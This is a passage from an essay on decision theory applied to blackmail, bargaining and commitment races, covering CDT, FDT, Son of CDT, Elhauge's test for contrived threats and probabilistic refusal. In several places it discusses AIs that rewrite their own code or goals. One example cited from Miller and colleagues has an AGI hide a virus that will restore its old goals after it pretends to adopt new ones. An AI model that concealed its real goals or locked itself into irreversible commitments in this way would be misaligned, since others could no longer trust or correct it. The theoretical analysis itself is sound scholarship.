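In general, the program chooses a procedure, usually called "Son of CDT", that takes account of its influence on copies and predictions only if the change causes those copies and predictions. In Arbital's example, an agent gains the power to modify itself at 7 a.m. and faces Newcomb's problem at 9. The agent takes one box if the predictor scanned its brain at 8, but both boxes if she scanned it at 6, even though the earlier scan is just as informative because it lets her foresee the change at 7. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that this agent creates, however much later, will also take one box only if the scan came after 7 a.m.

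Son of CDT therefore refuses a blackmailer who read the new program and pays one who read the old program. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem illustrates the second case. A researcher has the original code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost the program and himself $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. He knows that the program can rewrite itself before he decides.

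If the program modified itself to refuse, the threatener would have foreseen this from the original code and left the program alone. But under CDT, the program treats his forecast as independent of anything it does now. If he has forecast payment, refusing would only add $50 million to its losses, so the program does not modify itself. If it is certain that he has forecast payment, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being made to refuse. It would reject the change even before he obtained the code, because he will read the original version either way.

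CDT does not recommend building a successor that follows functional decision theory (FDT), even though such a successor would do better against this researcher. It would do better only because he would have foreseen it, and CDT does not count that as a benefit of the program's choice. A follower of FDT has no comparable wish to change. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even with the blackmail letter in her hand, she would see no advantage in switching to CDT just long enough to pay.

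### Timing the change

Suppose a program that follows CDT takes the woman's place, losing 10 if it pays and 50 if the blackmailer publishes. He reads programs perfectly, his threat is credible, and he makes it only if he expects payment. The program is about to rewrite itself. With probability q, he has already read the old version and concluded that it would pay. Otherwise he will read the new version.

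If the program doesn't modify itself, it loses 10. If it does, and can tell from a letter which version the writer read, it does best to pay writers who read the old version and refuse those who read the new one. Readers of the new version then send no letter, so the program loses 10 only when the writer read the old version, which averages to a loss of 10q.

If the program can't tell which version a letter's writer has read, it has to give every letter the same answer. Refusing them all deters readers of the new version, but a reader of the old version will still write and then publish, for an average loss of 50q. That is better than losing 10 only if q is below 1/5. The program can't make a rule of paying on the grounds that only readers of the old version would write to a program that refuses, because readers of the new version would see the rule and write too.

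| Chance that he read the old version | Loss if unmodified | Average loss if it can tell readers apart | Average loss if it refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 25 |

A program that had refused from the start would lose nothing in any row, since he would never have read a version that paid.

Whether the program can avoid losing to an early reader depends on how he made his forecast. If he noted what the old program did without considering that it might change, his letter will come whatever the program does, and a follower of FDT in its position would pay him too. If he worked out how the program would rewrite itself, as the researcher does in Retro Blackmail, he would never have written to a program that was going to make itself refuse everyone. Son of CDT and FDT disagree only about this second kind of early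 reader.

Under CDT, the program cannot count that benefit, but it can be unsure what such a reader has forecast. Let c be its estimate of the chance that an early reader has forecast payment. If the program changes itself to refuse everyone, it loses 50qc on average. If it leaves itself unchanged, it loses 10(1 − q) + 10qc. So if it can't tell readers apart, it prefers refusing everyone when q is below 1/(1 + 4c). When c is 1, this gives the limit of 1/5, and when c is one-half, the limit is 1/3. The limit rises as the program becomes more doubtful that an early reader has forecast payment.

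### Is CDT with precommitment enough?

Some people argue that self-modification makes a new decision theory such as FDT largely unnecessary. CDT is fairly simple to state, and it already recommends binding oneself before a prediction, as Schwarz and other causal theorists accept.

The main reply is that a commitment can come too late. One forecaster might examine an agent a minute before it modifies itself and another a minute after, and both might learn the same thing about how it will behave. An agent following Son of CDT still responds to them differently. A defender can say that the agent should have modified itself sooner, and an AI might do so in its first moments. The commitment would then come too late only for forecasts based on the AI's original code, but its programmers will have that code, and so will anyone who steals it from them.

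The defender might build the commitment into the theory, so that the agent follows the policy with the best causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein consider such a version of CDT. Like the causal version of Meacham's rule, it still recommends paying when the forecast was made too early for the agent to influence, as in Retro Blackmail.

A bolder proposal is to act as one would have committed oneself to act before the universe began. Such a commitment would precede every forecast ever made. But no agent existed then to make it, so the proposal no longer rests on what an agent can cause, which was the attraction of CDT. It also leaves a gap when two distant civilisations independently build AIs that happen to reason alike, and the AIs later meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI's commitment, however early, could have caused the other to cooperate. A follower of FDT could still cooperate because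 the two run the same reasoning. The gap matters less for blackmail, where the threatener has usually learned something about his target.

Another reply is that nobody can foresee every situation in which a commitment would help. This is less serious for son of CDT. Arbital points out that the agent doesn't need a list of future problems, only a general rule about which predictions its self-modification can affect. But the rule doesn't help an agent who first thinks about such problems when a threat arrives.

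The remaining reply is that people have weak control over their later choices. A program can store a decision and check it before acting, but a person who has resolved to refuse may still give in, and a half-hearted resolution can leave her worse off than planning to pay. This is a good reason to doubt that "just commit yourself" is adequate advice for people, but it gives little reason to prefer FDT, because someone who can't keep a resolution will probably also struggle to follow FDT when a blackmailer is about to ruin her.

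Arbital also objects to CDT on grounds of coherence. CDT requires studying two subjects, how to decide rationally and what supposedly irrational procedure a rational agent would force on her future self. Logical decision theory, Arbital's name for the family that includes FDT, needs only one. But coherence alone can't settle the matter. Arbital gives the example of a rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option, which would recommend its own use because "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical". FDT's coherence therefore counts in its favor only for people who already find its answers acceptable, including its advice to refuse once the letter has come.

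### Whether there is any act of committing

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov rejected an assumption both sides of this dispute share, that committing oneself is a separate act. He argued that an agent's program already fixes how it will respond to every situation, including whether it will rewrite itself and how the new version will behave. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the blackmailer or his target committed first. An agent that seems to make a commitment is finding out what its own program will do, or letting someone else know.

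Other participants objected that a program can obviously change, since it can edit its own file, recompile it and run the result. People change too. Someone still considering a difficult policy may abandon it under pressure, then keep to it an hour later because she has since made up her mind. Nesov accepted that an agent may run one procedure at ten o'clock and a different one at eleven, and that the idea of commitment is useful for human beings. He denied only that the agent's decision changes what was going to happen at eleven.

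The two sides would mostly have predicted the same behaviour, so they were partly arguing about words. But Nesov's view matters for son of CDT. If a blackmailer can follow the old program through its own rewriting, he learns the same thing from either version, and it seems arbitrary to pay him if he read one and refuse if he read the other. But if he can see only what a program currently does, rewriting it changes what he learns.

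Nesov's view doesn't by itself show that a target should refuse. A program that follows CDT also has a fixed response to the letter, which is to pay. Another participant concluded that whenever an agent wishes she had committed herself earlier, she should act as if she had. This is the bridging principle again, and a causal theorist can reject it while accepting everything Nesov says about programs.

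### Changing what one wants

A target can also keep her decision theory and change her goals. Like the proud person in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the woman would refuse under CDT if her disutility from paying rose by more than 40, or if her disutility from exposure fell below 10. Either change would give her a reason to refuse when the letter came, which avoids Kavka's difficulty.

An agent normally has good reason to keep its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it has now. A program whose goal is to make paperclips will usually expect to make fewer if it switches its goal to thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues think an AGI would make an exception when three conditions hold: the change serves its present goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goals. Blackmail can meet all three. If an AGI publicly gave itself a strong aversion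 to paying, potential blackmailers who believed the change was real would probably leave it alone. Miller and colleagues suggest the same defence against someone who threatens an astronomical harm that he almost certainly can't inflict. Without it, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough harm could make paying seem worthwhile.

A new aversion has one advantage for the woman over the contract that took 30 from her whenever she paid. If the aversion is too weak to stop her from paying, she feels worse when she pays, but by the goals she had when she chose the change, she loses 10 instead of 40. If it is strong enough, she still risks losing 50, by those same goals, if the man writes anyway.

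New goals can also expose an agent to new threats. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AGI that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful AGI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for having no paperclips. The first AGI now hates the only thing it originally wanted, though it accepted both changes willingly. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have agreed to the first change only with a safeguard against later changes that would be bad by its original goals.

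Other agents may suspect that a change is temporary. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that adopts new goals but hides a virus near its code to restore the old ones later. The new version would not want its goals reversed, so it would have to spend resources searching for anything its earlier self had hidden. A blackmailer who suspected that the woman had done something similar might wait for her old fear of exposure to return.

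The hardest part may be making the new aversion narrow enough. Miller and colleagues point out that a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 does not, and neither does a barista who withholds a $3.95 coffee until the customer pays. They add that an AGI might want to refuse blackmail and still be able to bribe some enemies to become allies. An overly broad aversion to paying under pressure could easily cost more than it saved. If it spared the woman one demand for 10 but made her reject a business deal worth 15 because the other side had threatened to walk away, she would be 5 worse off than if she had never changed.

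## Which demands to refuse, and how firmly

Whether the woman uses a trust deed, a resolution to refuse or a new aversion to paying, she has to distinguish blackmailers from hard bargainers. If her rule is too narrow, blackmailers will reword their letters to get round it, but if it is too broad, she will refuse to pay even her mortgage lender and lose her house.

### Three tests

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick compared a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. If refusing would leave the listener worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a robber and a salesman. A passer-by who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the salesman is making an offer.

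But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens and a threat compared with what ought to happen. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers, so the slave is being threatened. The recipient doesn't always prefer the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* cites Nozick's case of a drug dealer who usually charges an addict $20 and now demands an unpleasant task as well. The addict presumably prefers the usual sale to no sale, so the usual sale is the baseline.

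In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) calls a threat "contrived" if the speaker would not have done the harmful thing had he been unable to threaten it. If he would have done it anyway, he is giving an uncontrived warning. Elhauge proposes that courts use this distinction to decide which agreements to enforce.

His argument ranks three outcomes by the threatener's preferences: things stay as they are (C), the target gives in (M), or the threatener carries out the threat (T). The threatener must like M best, or he would not have made the demand. If M > T > C, the demand is a warning. Silencing him only makes the harm certain, because he prefers it to leaving things as they are, and both sides lose a deal they would have preferred. If M > C > T, the threat is contrived, and silencing him leaves things as they are. For the man with the letters,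 C is 0 and T is −4, the cost of publishing, so his threat is contrived. The newspaper's offer of 6 would raise T to 2 and make the same demand a warning.

A third test, which suits the reasoning behind functional decision theory (FDT), is whether the speaker would do the harm if nothing could influence the target. This "influence test" nearly always gives the same result as Elhauge's. The results can differ when the harm itself conveys the threat. Suppose the man cannot write to the woman, but can publish one letter and expect her to come and ask the price of the rest. He would publish it even though he could not communicate a threat, so on a literal reading of Elhauge's definition the publication is uncontrived. Under the influence test it is part of a threat, because he would gain nothing if she could not respond. Elhauge himself reasons this way about people who withhold work day by day,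 so the two tests differ mostly in wording.

### A lender, a union and a seller

Suppose a borrower owes $200,000 on a house that would sell for $150,000, and the lender tells her to pay or lose it. The lender would repossess even if nothing could make her pay, so this is a warning under both Elhauge's test and the influence test. The lender is not making a threat by Nozick's baseline either, since borrowers who stop paying normally lose their homes and have agreed to this.

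The case is harder if repossession would cost more than the house is worth, because the lender might then repossess only to keep other borrowers paying. If all borrowers ignored such demands, lenders would stop seizing such houses, but they would also stop lending. The borrower accepted the risk of repossession to get the loan, much as the hitchhiker promises to pay in order to get out of the desert. So it also matters whether the target gained from the arrangement that gives the other side its power, as the borrower did but the blackmailed woman, whose letters the blackmailer holds, did not.

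The case closest to a strike that Elhauge discusses is a 1902 court decision about fishermen. They had agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus 2 cents a salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not find replacements in time, so it agreed, but the court refused to enforce the new terms. Elhauge considers the threat contrived because leaving would have cost the men their wages and their fare home. If a rival had offered them $90, they would have left anyway, and the company would have benefited from the warning.

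Both demands could count as threats under Nozick's baseline, since the company expected the men to keep working. Elhauge objects that people nearly always expect the other party to perform a contract until they hear otherwise, so almost every demand to change a contract would count as a threat under this baseline.

Elhauge accepts that his test for contrived threats gives no answer when two sides are dividing a gain that neither could get elsewhere. Suppose a union's contract has expired. Its members could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, and the firm would pay up to $32 rather than lose them. The union demands $28 and threatens to strike, while the firm insists on paying only $22. If the firm could not be influenced, the members would take $21 rather than leave, so the union's threat is contrived. But if the union could not be influenced, the firm would pay $31, so its insistence on $22 is contrived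 too. Courts enforce the agreements that result from such bargaining.

A seller who walks away because another buyer will pay his price is giving a warning, however badly the first buyer needs the goods. If he has no other buyer, he is in the same position as the union. Under Nozick's baseline, both sellers are making offers, since buyers normally don't have the goods. The baseline works less well for a shop that raises its prices, which leaves customers worse off than they expected. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that such a shop is only making a poorer offer.

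| Demand | Nozick's baseline | Elhauge's test | Influence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender would profit by repossessing | Not a threat | Warning | Warning |
| Fishermen have a better offer | Threat, if the company expected them to stay | Warning | Warning |
| Union members have no better jobs | Threat, if the firm expected them to stay | No answer | Threats on both sides |
| Seller has another buyer | Offer | Warning | Warning |
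| Seller has no other buyer | Offer | No answer | Threats on both sides |

The seller may also have caused the buyer's predicament. Elhauge counts a threat as contrived if the seller misled the buyer into giving up her other options and then raised the price. The philosopher David Zimmerman made a similar point about an employer who offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. In both cases, the offer should be compared with what the buyer or worker could have had without the interference.

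A single demand can be part warning and part threat. In an example from American contract law, a supplier has promised metal castings at 50 cents, but the price of metal rises and he demands 75. His rivals charge 55 but would take months to deliver. Elhauge thinks that refusing to supply at 50 cents could be a warning, but that holding out for 75 is contrived. The blackmailer with an offer from the newspaper gains 2 by publishing, so he would keep quiet for anything above 2. If he demands 10, the woman would be unwise to pay nothing, but most of the demand is only an attempt to get more than he needs.

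### Threateners who have made themselves willing

These tests are harder to apply when the threatener has changed his own incentives. By Schelling's definition, the blackmailer's deposit of 5 turns his threat into a warning, because he would want to publish if the woman refused. He can also send an agent with no authority to back down, or brood until he hates anyone who refuses him so much that publishing is worth 5 to him. If the woman considers only what will happen now, all three threats look like warnings.

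Elhauge argues that the threat is still contrived, because the man would not have made the deposit if he could not have used it to threaten her. Nozick reached a similar conclusion about an employer who would rather stay in business but commits himself to closing if his workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), another handout in the same series, classifies this as a threat. An employer who really prefers to close, and says so only to inform the workers, is giving a warning. The handout treats the case as disputed if the employer would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote.

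Contract law, too, tends to discount reasons that a party creates for itself. Elhauge cites a court that required the reason for changing a contract to be outside the control of the party who wanted the change. The law also gives little weight to anger, because people can fake it or work themselves up on purpose. Elhauge accepts that this will sometimes penalise people who are sincerely angry.

The argument for looking back is that if targets defy reluctant threateners but pay determined ones, threateners have a reason to become determined. The deposit costs the man nothing if she pays, so he might as well make it. If he foresees that she will refuse despite the deposit, making it and writing to her would leave him with −5, so he does better to leave her alone. When he sends an agent, his reason for sending the agent matters, not whether the agent has any choice.

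The objection is that the woman then suffers a harm she could have avoided. Suppose she receives identical letters from two men, one vengeful by nature and the other by training. Both will publish if she refuses. It seems odd to pay one and defy the other when defying either man leaves her 40 worse off than paying him. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should pay both, because she cannot now change how either man came to be vengeful.

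A defender of refusal can answer that the history matters because it shows whether her readiness to refuse could have prevented the threat. This is a good answer, but it supports a narrower rule than "refuse every contrived threat". Suppose the second man trained himself to be vengeful because he had read that most people pay, and he cannot tell who will. His vengefulness is contrived, but he would have written to her whatever her policy was, just as the ransomware gang would have. Her refusal therefore prevents nothing unless many other people reason as she does.

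The same consideration limits how far back she should look. People may have evolved to get angry partly because anger makes others give way. If so, even natural anger is in a sense a device for gaining leverage, but no policy of hers could have affected its evolution. She should treat a naturally vengeful man much as she would treat a storm. She needs to know whether this man would have become dangerous to her if people like her had been known to refuse.

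She often won't be able to tell which kind of man is threatening her, because a trained man has good reason to pretend he was born vengeful. Suppose trained men can foresee her answer and leave refusers alone, while naturally vengeful men write to everyone. If she must give every letter the same answer, she is like the program that couldn't tell its readers apart, and refusing is the better policy only if fewer than a fifth of the men are naturally vengeful.

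Looking back can also count in favour of a hard bargainer. In 1849 three whaling ships came upon a fourth stranded in the Arctic and bought its oil for very little. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Elhauge agrees, because the buyers would still have profited at the usual salvage rate and so would have taken the oil anyway. But suppose they had made a business of searching for wrecks, and the usual rate did not cover the cost of searching. They would not have been there without the prospect of a higher price, so their demand for one would have been a warning rather than a threat.

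### Refusing by degrees

When two sides are dividing a gain, both may be using contrived threats, so refusing all such threats would prevent most deals. Yudkowsky proposed a rule for these cases in a novel, using a standard experiment called the ultimatum game. The proposer suggests how to divide 12 units, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

A responder who accepts anything above zero can expect very low offers. One who refuses anything below an even split of 6 gives the proposer a reason to offer 6, but she gets nothing if he offers 5 by mistake. Yudkowsky's responder accepts low offers only some of the time. If the proposer offers her 5 and keeps 7, she accepts with a probability just under 6/7. His expected payoff is then slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6, so he would have done better to offer an even split.

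Let F be the proposer's fair share and x the larger share he asks for. If she accepts with probability p, he expects px. She can make overreaching unprofitable by keeping p below F/x, so that px < F. If his fair share is 6 and he asks for 8, for example, p must be below 6/8, or 75%. Yudkowsky adds that she should go a little further below the limit as offers get worse, so that the proposer expects less the more he asks for. The percentages below are one way of doing this.

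| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | She accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 85% | 5.95 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 74% | 5.92 | 2.96 |
| 9 | 3 | 65% | 5.85 | 1.95 |
| 11 | 1 | 52% | 5.72 | 0.52 |

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online post about the rule, objected that the rule cannot get a higher offer from a rational proposer than flatly refusing anything below half would, and that it might even tempt an optimist to make a low offer and hope it is accepted. Both points are right. The rule's advantage is that it wastes less when the proposer makes an unfair offer anyway.

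The same calculation shows how firmly the woman needs to refuse blackmail. If the man is bound to publish after a refusal, he gains by writing only when the chance that she pays is above 5/14, or about 36%. She could therefore pay 35% of the time and still give him no reason to write. If he wrote by mistake, she would lose 36 on average instead of the 50 she would lose by always refusing.

If he has trained himself to enjoy publishing, the calculation depends on which of his goals she uses. By his new goals, a refusal leaves him with 0, so any chance of payment makes writing worthwhile. By the goals he had when he decided to train himself, a refusal still leaves him with −5, and the limit is still 5/14. She should use the old goals if he based his decision to train on a forecast of her answer.

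### Why the rule needs something behind it

Once the proposer offers 5, a responder who follows CDT compares 5 with 0 and accepts. Even if her rule is to roll a die and refuse on certain numbers, she is still better off taking the 5 when one of those numbers comes up. A proposer who knows this can ignore the die. *Probabilistic Negotiation* assumes that the responder has somehow "locked in" her probabilities beforehand. She could do this with a machine that rolls and answers for her. Otherwise, she needs a reputation to protect, or a decision theory such as FDT, under which she carries out the best policy even when it requires refusing.

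The post's writer tried the rule at work before an annual performance review. He told his boss he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and would stay with 90% probability for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss did not see the roll. The writer had offered a way to make the result verifiable, but the company didn't think it necessary. The story shows that someone can announce such a policy without causing offence, at least in a team that analyses financial risk, but not that he would have resigned on a bad roll or that the policy improved his rating.

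The influence test also has an awkward consequence, because it counts the responder's policy of sometimes refusing the 5 as a contrived threat. She would take the 5 if the proposer could not be influenced. A proposer who ignored all contrived threats would therefore offer her 1, whatever her policy. She can answer that she is using the threat only to get a fair share, whereas he is using his position to get more than a fair share. That may be a good answer, but it relies on a standard of fairness that neither Elhauge's test nor the influence test provides.

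### Disagreement about what is fair

The union and the firm have $12 an hour to divide, the gap between $20 and $32, so an even split means a wage of $26. Suppose the union sincerely believes that its members could earn $22 elsewhere. It then sees only $10 to divide and considers $27 the fair wage. To the firm, this looks like a demand for $7 of the $12. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the firm accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. If it refused outright, both sides would lose the whole gain because of an honest disagreement about the job market.

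The loss grows with the size of the disagreement. If a proposer thinks he is due 9 of the 12 units, the probabilities in the table mean that negotiations fail about a third of the time. The responder can reduce the loss by revising her idea of what is fair, but she should be careful about what persuades her. In a wage negotiation, evidence about wages elsewhere is a good reason for the firm to change its view, but the union's insistence is not, because every union would insist if that worked.

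New offers after a refusal cause a similar problem. If the responder judges each offer separately by the table, the proposer can ask for 11 first and offer an even split if she refuses. His expected gain is 0.52 × 11 + 0.48 × 6 = 8.6 units. To stop this, she has to treat a refusal as final or plan for the whole series of offers. If she treats it as final, she loses some good deals, because a proposer may improve his offer after learning something new.

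The rule also works for any share the responder calls fair, even a greedy one. If she decides that 9 units are hers, she can set her probabilities so that a proposer who keeps more than 3 expects less than 3. A proposer who follows CDT will then give her the 9. One commenter suggested a simpler greedy policy, accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. This backfires even if the proposer goes along with it, because his best reply is to offer her 8 units. She accepts that offer only four times in nine, so she expects about 3.6 units, much less than the 6 she would get from an even split.

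A proposer with his own standard of fairness may not give way. If he sincerely thinks that 7:5 is fair, he may regard her occasional refusals as an attempt to extort a unit from him. He could get 6 for certain by offering 6:6, slightly more than the 5.95 he expects from insisting on 7:5. But by her own reasoning, he should be willing to give up that small difference to avoid rewarding what he sees as a threat.

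## When both sides can commit

A responder who insists on 6 units and a proposer who insists on 7 can each gain by binding themselves if the other hasn't. If both bind themselves, they get nothing, so the power to commit can leave both sides worse off than if neither had it.

Suppose two sides have 10 to divide. Each decides, without knowing what the other is doing, whether to commit to taking 7 or to wait. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one commits, the other sees this and takes the remaining 3. If both commit, they cannot agree and both get 0.

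Committing brings 7 instead of 5 if the other side waits, but 0 instead of 3 if the other side also commits. One side committing while the other waits is therefore an equilibrium. Each side would rather be the one that commits, and nothing in the situation determines which side that will be.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. Let p be the chance that the other side commits. Committing brings 7(1 − p) on average, and waiting brings 3p + 5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4, so each side commits 40% of the time. Both commit 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and then the talks fail. Each side's expected payoff is 4.2, compared with 5 if neither could commit.

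Neither side can solve the problem by unilaterally giving up the option to commit. If one side visibly couldn't commit, the other would, and the first would get only 3. Repeating the calculation for other demands shows that both sides do worse when they can commit to larger demands, because each is more tempted to commit.

| Share a side can commit to | Chance that each commits | Chance that talks fail | Each side expects |
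|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

The economist Vincent Crawford used commitments of this kind in 1982 to explain why bargainers sometimes fail to agree. In his model, both sides state demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then decides whether to do so. Neither knows these losses when it makes its demand, so each may demand a lot in the hope that the other will lose less by backing down than by holding firm.

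Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic result in 2008. In their model, trying to commit slightly reduces a side's payoff, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If attempts never fail, one possible outcome is that one side takes everything and the other doesn't try to commit. If attempts can fail (q < 1), the only outcome that survives the elimination of plainly inferior strategies ends in conflict with probability q².

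The division example shows why a slightly unreliable device can be worse than a perfect one. Suppose each side can try to commit to taking all 10. A side that is certain its opponent has committed has no reason to pay for an attempt of its own, since it will get nothing either way. But if the opponent's attempt might have failed, a successful attempt would bring 10 in that case instead of 5, so both sides try. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, talks fail 81% of the time, and each side expects 0.95 before the cost of trying. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* concludes that such clashes may be unavoidable when the parties can try to commit only before the talks begin.

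Clashes do less damage when commitments wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the two sides start with incompatible commitments and settle once one side's commitment lapses, so they lose time but not the whole prize. The quicker commitments decay, the more equal the terms. When there are more than two bargainers, the voting rule also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but never if a majority is enough. One likely reason is that a majority can leave a stubborn member out of the deal.

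Blackmail is less symmetrical, but the woman with the letters faces a similar decision. Suppose the man will bind himself to publish unless he first learns that she has set up a trust. Without a trust, she loses 10. With one, she loses nothing if he learns of it before binding himself and 50 if he doesn't. She should therefore set up the trust only if she thinks the chance of reaching him in time is above 80%. This gives her a reason to act early and him a reason to bind himself before he hears from her.

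### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. When two such agents meet, each gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, a situation Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

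The race pushes agents to commit before they have thought much. An agent that spends longer studying the situation will choose a better commitment, but in the meantime it may learn that the other side has already committed, and then its best response is to yield. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each does better individually by committing early.

In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent moves first if the other agent has learned of its commitment before making its own choice, even if the commitment itself comes later in time. Suppose one AI decides in 2040 and another in 2060. If the earlier AI correctly predicts that the later one will insist on 7, and so settles for 3, the later AI has in effect moved first. If neither has learned anything about the other, both may commit to 7, and they will discover the clash only when they meet. Accurately predicting a commitment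 has the same effect as seeing it, so an agent can lose its advantage just by thinking carefully about the other side.

The danger remains even when both sides have good intentions. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, and the other uses a rival standard, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

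The two standards can differ. Suppose two AIs have 10 units to divide. A values every unit equally, while B values its first 5 units equally and has no use for more. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 5, so A gets 6⅔ and B gets 3⅓, two-thirds of the maximum for each. If A has bound itself to the second standard and B to the first, their demands exceed the total by 1⅔ units, and each regards the other as the bully.

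An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they might commit before they are wise enough to do so, because the race rewards committing early. Another objection is that people rarely fight ruinous wars over threats. He answers that an AI, unlike a person, could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, and might find that commitment easier to prove. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to worry about their reputation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

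Kokotajlo offered all this as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and wasn't certain the problem was a big one, but his argument shows that a race is possible among agents with the motives he describes. How often it would end in disaster depends on how well they predict each other and how much they know when they commit.

### Whether updateless agents escape the race

Kokotajlo thought that becoming updateless resembles making a great many commitments at once, so agents in a race to commit would want to do it as soon as possible. Others think updatelessness ends the race, because an updateless agent's policy already covers what to do on learning that the other side has committed. The agent then yields only if yielding was already part of the best policy. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that such an agent never needs to avoid information, unless someone is willing to accept a loss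 to punish it for having learned something.

Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Abram Demski, replied in 2024 that the best policy depends on the beliefs the agent starts with. Suppose two updateless agents in the division example each treat the other's policy as independent of their own. Insisting on 7 is then the better policy for an agent that thinks the other is less than 40% likely to insist too.

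| First agent's estimate that the other will insist | Second agent's estimate | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

In every row, each agent follows the policy that was best by its own starting beliefs. In the first row, both would have done better with different beliefs, but neither can fix this just by learning more before it acts. Learning that the other side insists helps an agent only if it changes its answer in response, and an agent known to do that gives others a reason to insist. Soto thinks every agent faces this trade-off between responding to what it learns and keeping its bargaining power. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent needn't avoid learning anything, but objects that it must decide in advance which information may affect its actions, and can decide badly.

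Two agents who know that they reason identically would both wait, because each can see that insisting would leave both with 0 and waiting would leave both with 5. The problem remains for agents who differ. Soto doubts that greater intelligence will necessarily remove the differences, because each agent's opponents may grow more capable as it does. He compares this to playing the board game Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier to beat as one improves.

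This affects the argument about agents who can't bind themselves. Two followers of causal decision theory (CDT) who can't commit have no commitments that could clash, and they get 5 each. Two updateless agents may both insist on 7 and get nothing, even though neither has a commitment device. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act can get the benefits of commitment without a device, but it also takes on the risks.

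One reply to Soto is that an updateless agent should use probabilistic acceptance, sometimes refusing to yield even after it learns that the other side has committed. If it accepts its 3 units less than 5/7 of the time, the other side averages less than 5 by insisting on 7 and would have done better to wait. This deters opponents who can foresee the policy and care about the loss. Soto objects that an opponent with a different idea of fairness might set out to punish this policy.

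*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it works out what the other side has done. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) The post also proposes graded penalties for demands that overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each penalty increases the other side's shortfall, so the other side imposes a larger penalty in return, until both have 47%.

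Under this rule, each side loses little if their demands overlap slightly, but a lot if the overlap is large. Two demands for 55% leave each side with 35%, and two demands for 60% leave each with 20%. If both sides ask for 70%, as in the division example, neither gets anything. The extra penalty is needed because without it an agent could ask for 70% at no risk, in case the other side wanted only 30%.

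Within days, the post's writer reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might see no harm in yielding to anyone who bound himself without knowing that it would yield, since by definition such people weren't responding to this exception. But then someone who commits blindly to an extreme demand still wins, so the race may start again. The woman with the letters faces the same problem if she pays every threatener whom her policy couldn't have influenced. She avoids pointless losses, but she also rewards people who bind themselves before thinking about her.

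Another approach would be a central registry that treats every commitment as provisional for a fixed period and lets the side that registered second withdraw if the two commitments conflict. The division example would then usually end in 7 and 3 instead of 0 and 0. This works only if the parties can't bind themselves elsewhere, and even then they still have a reason to register early.

### Committing on condition

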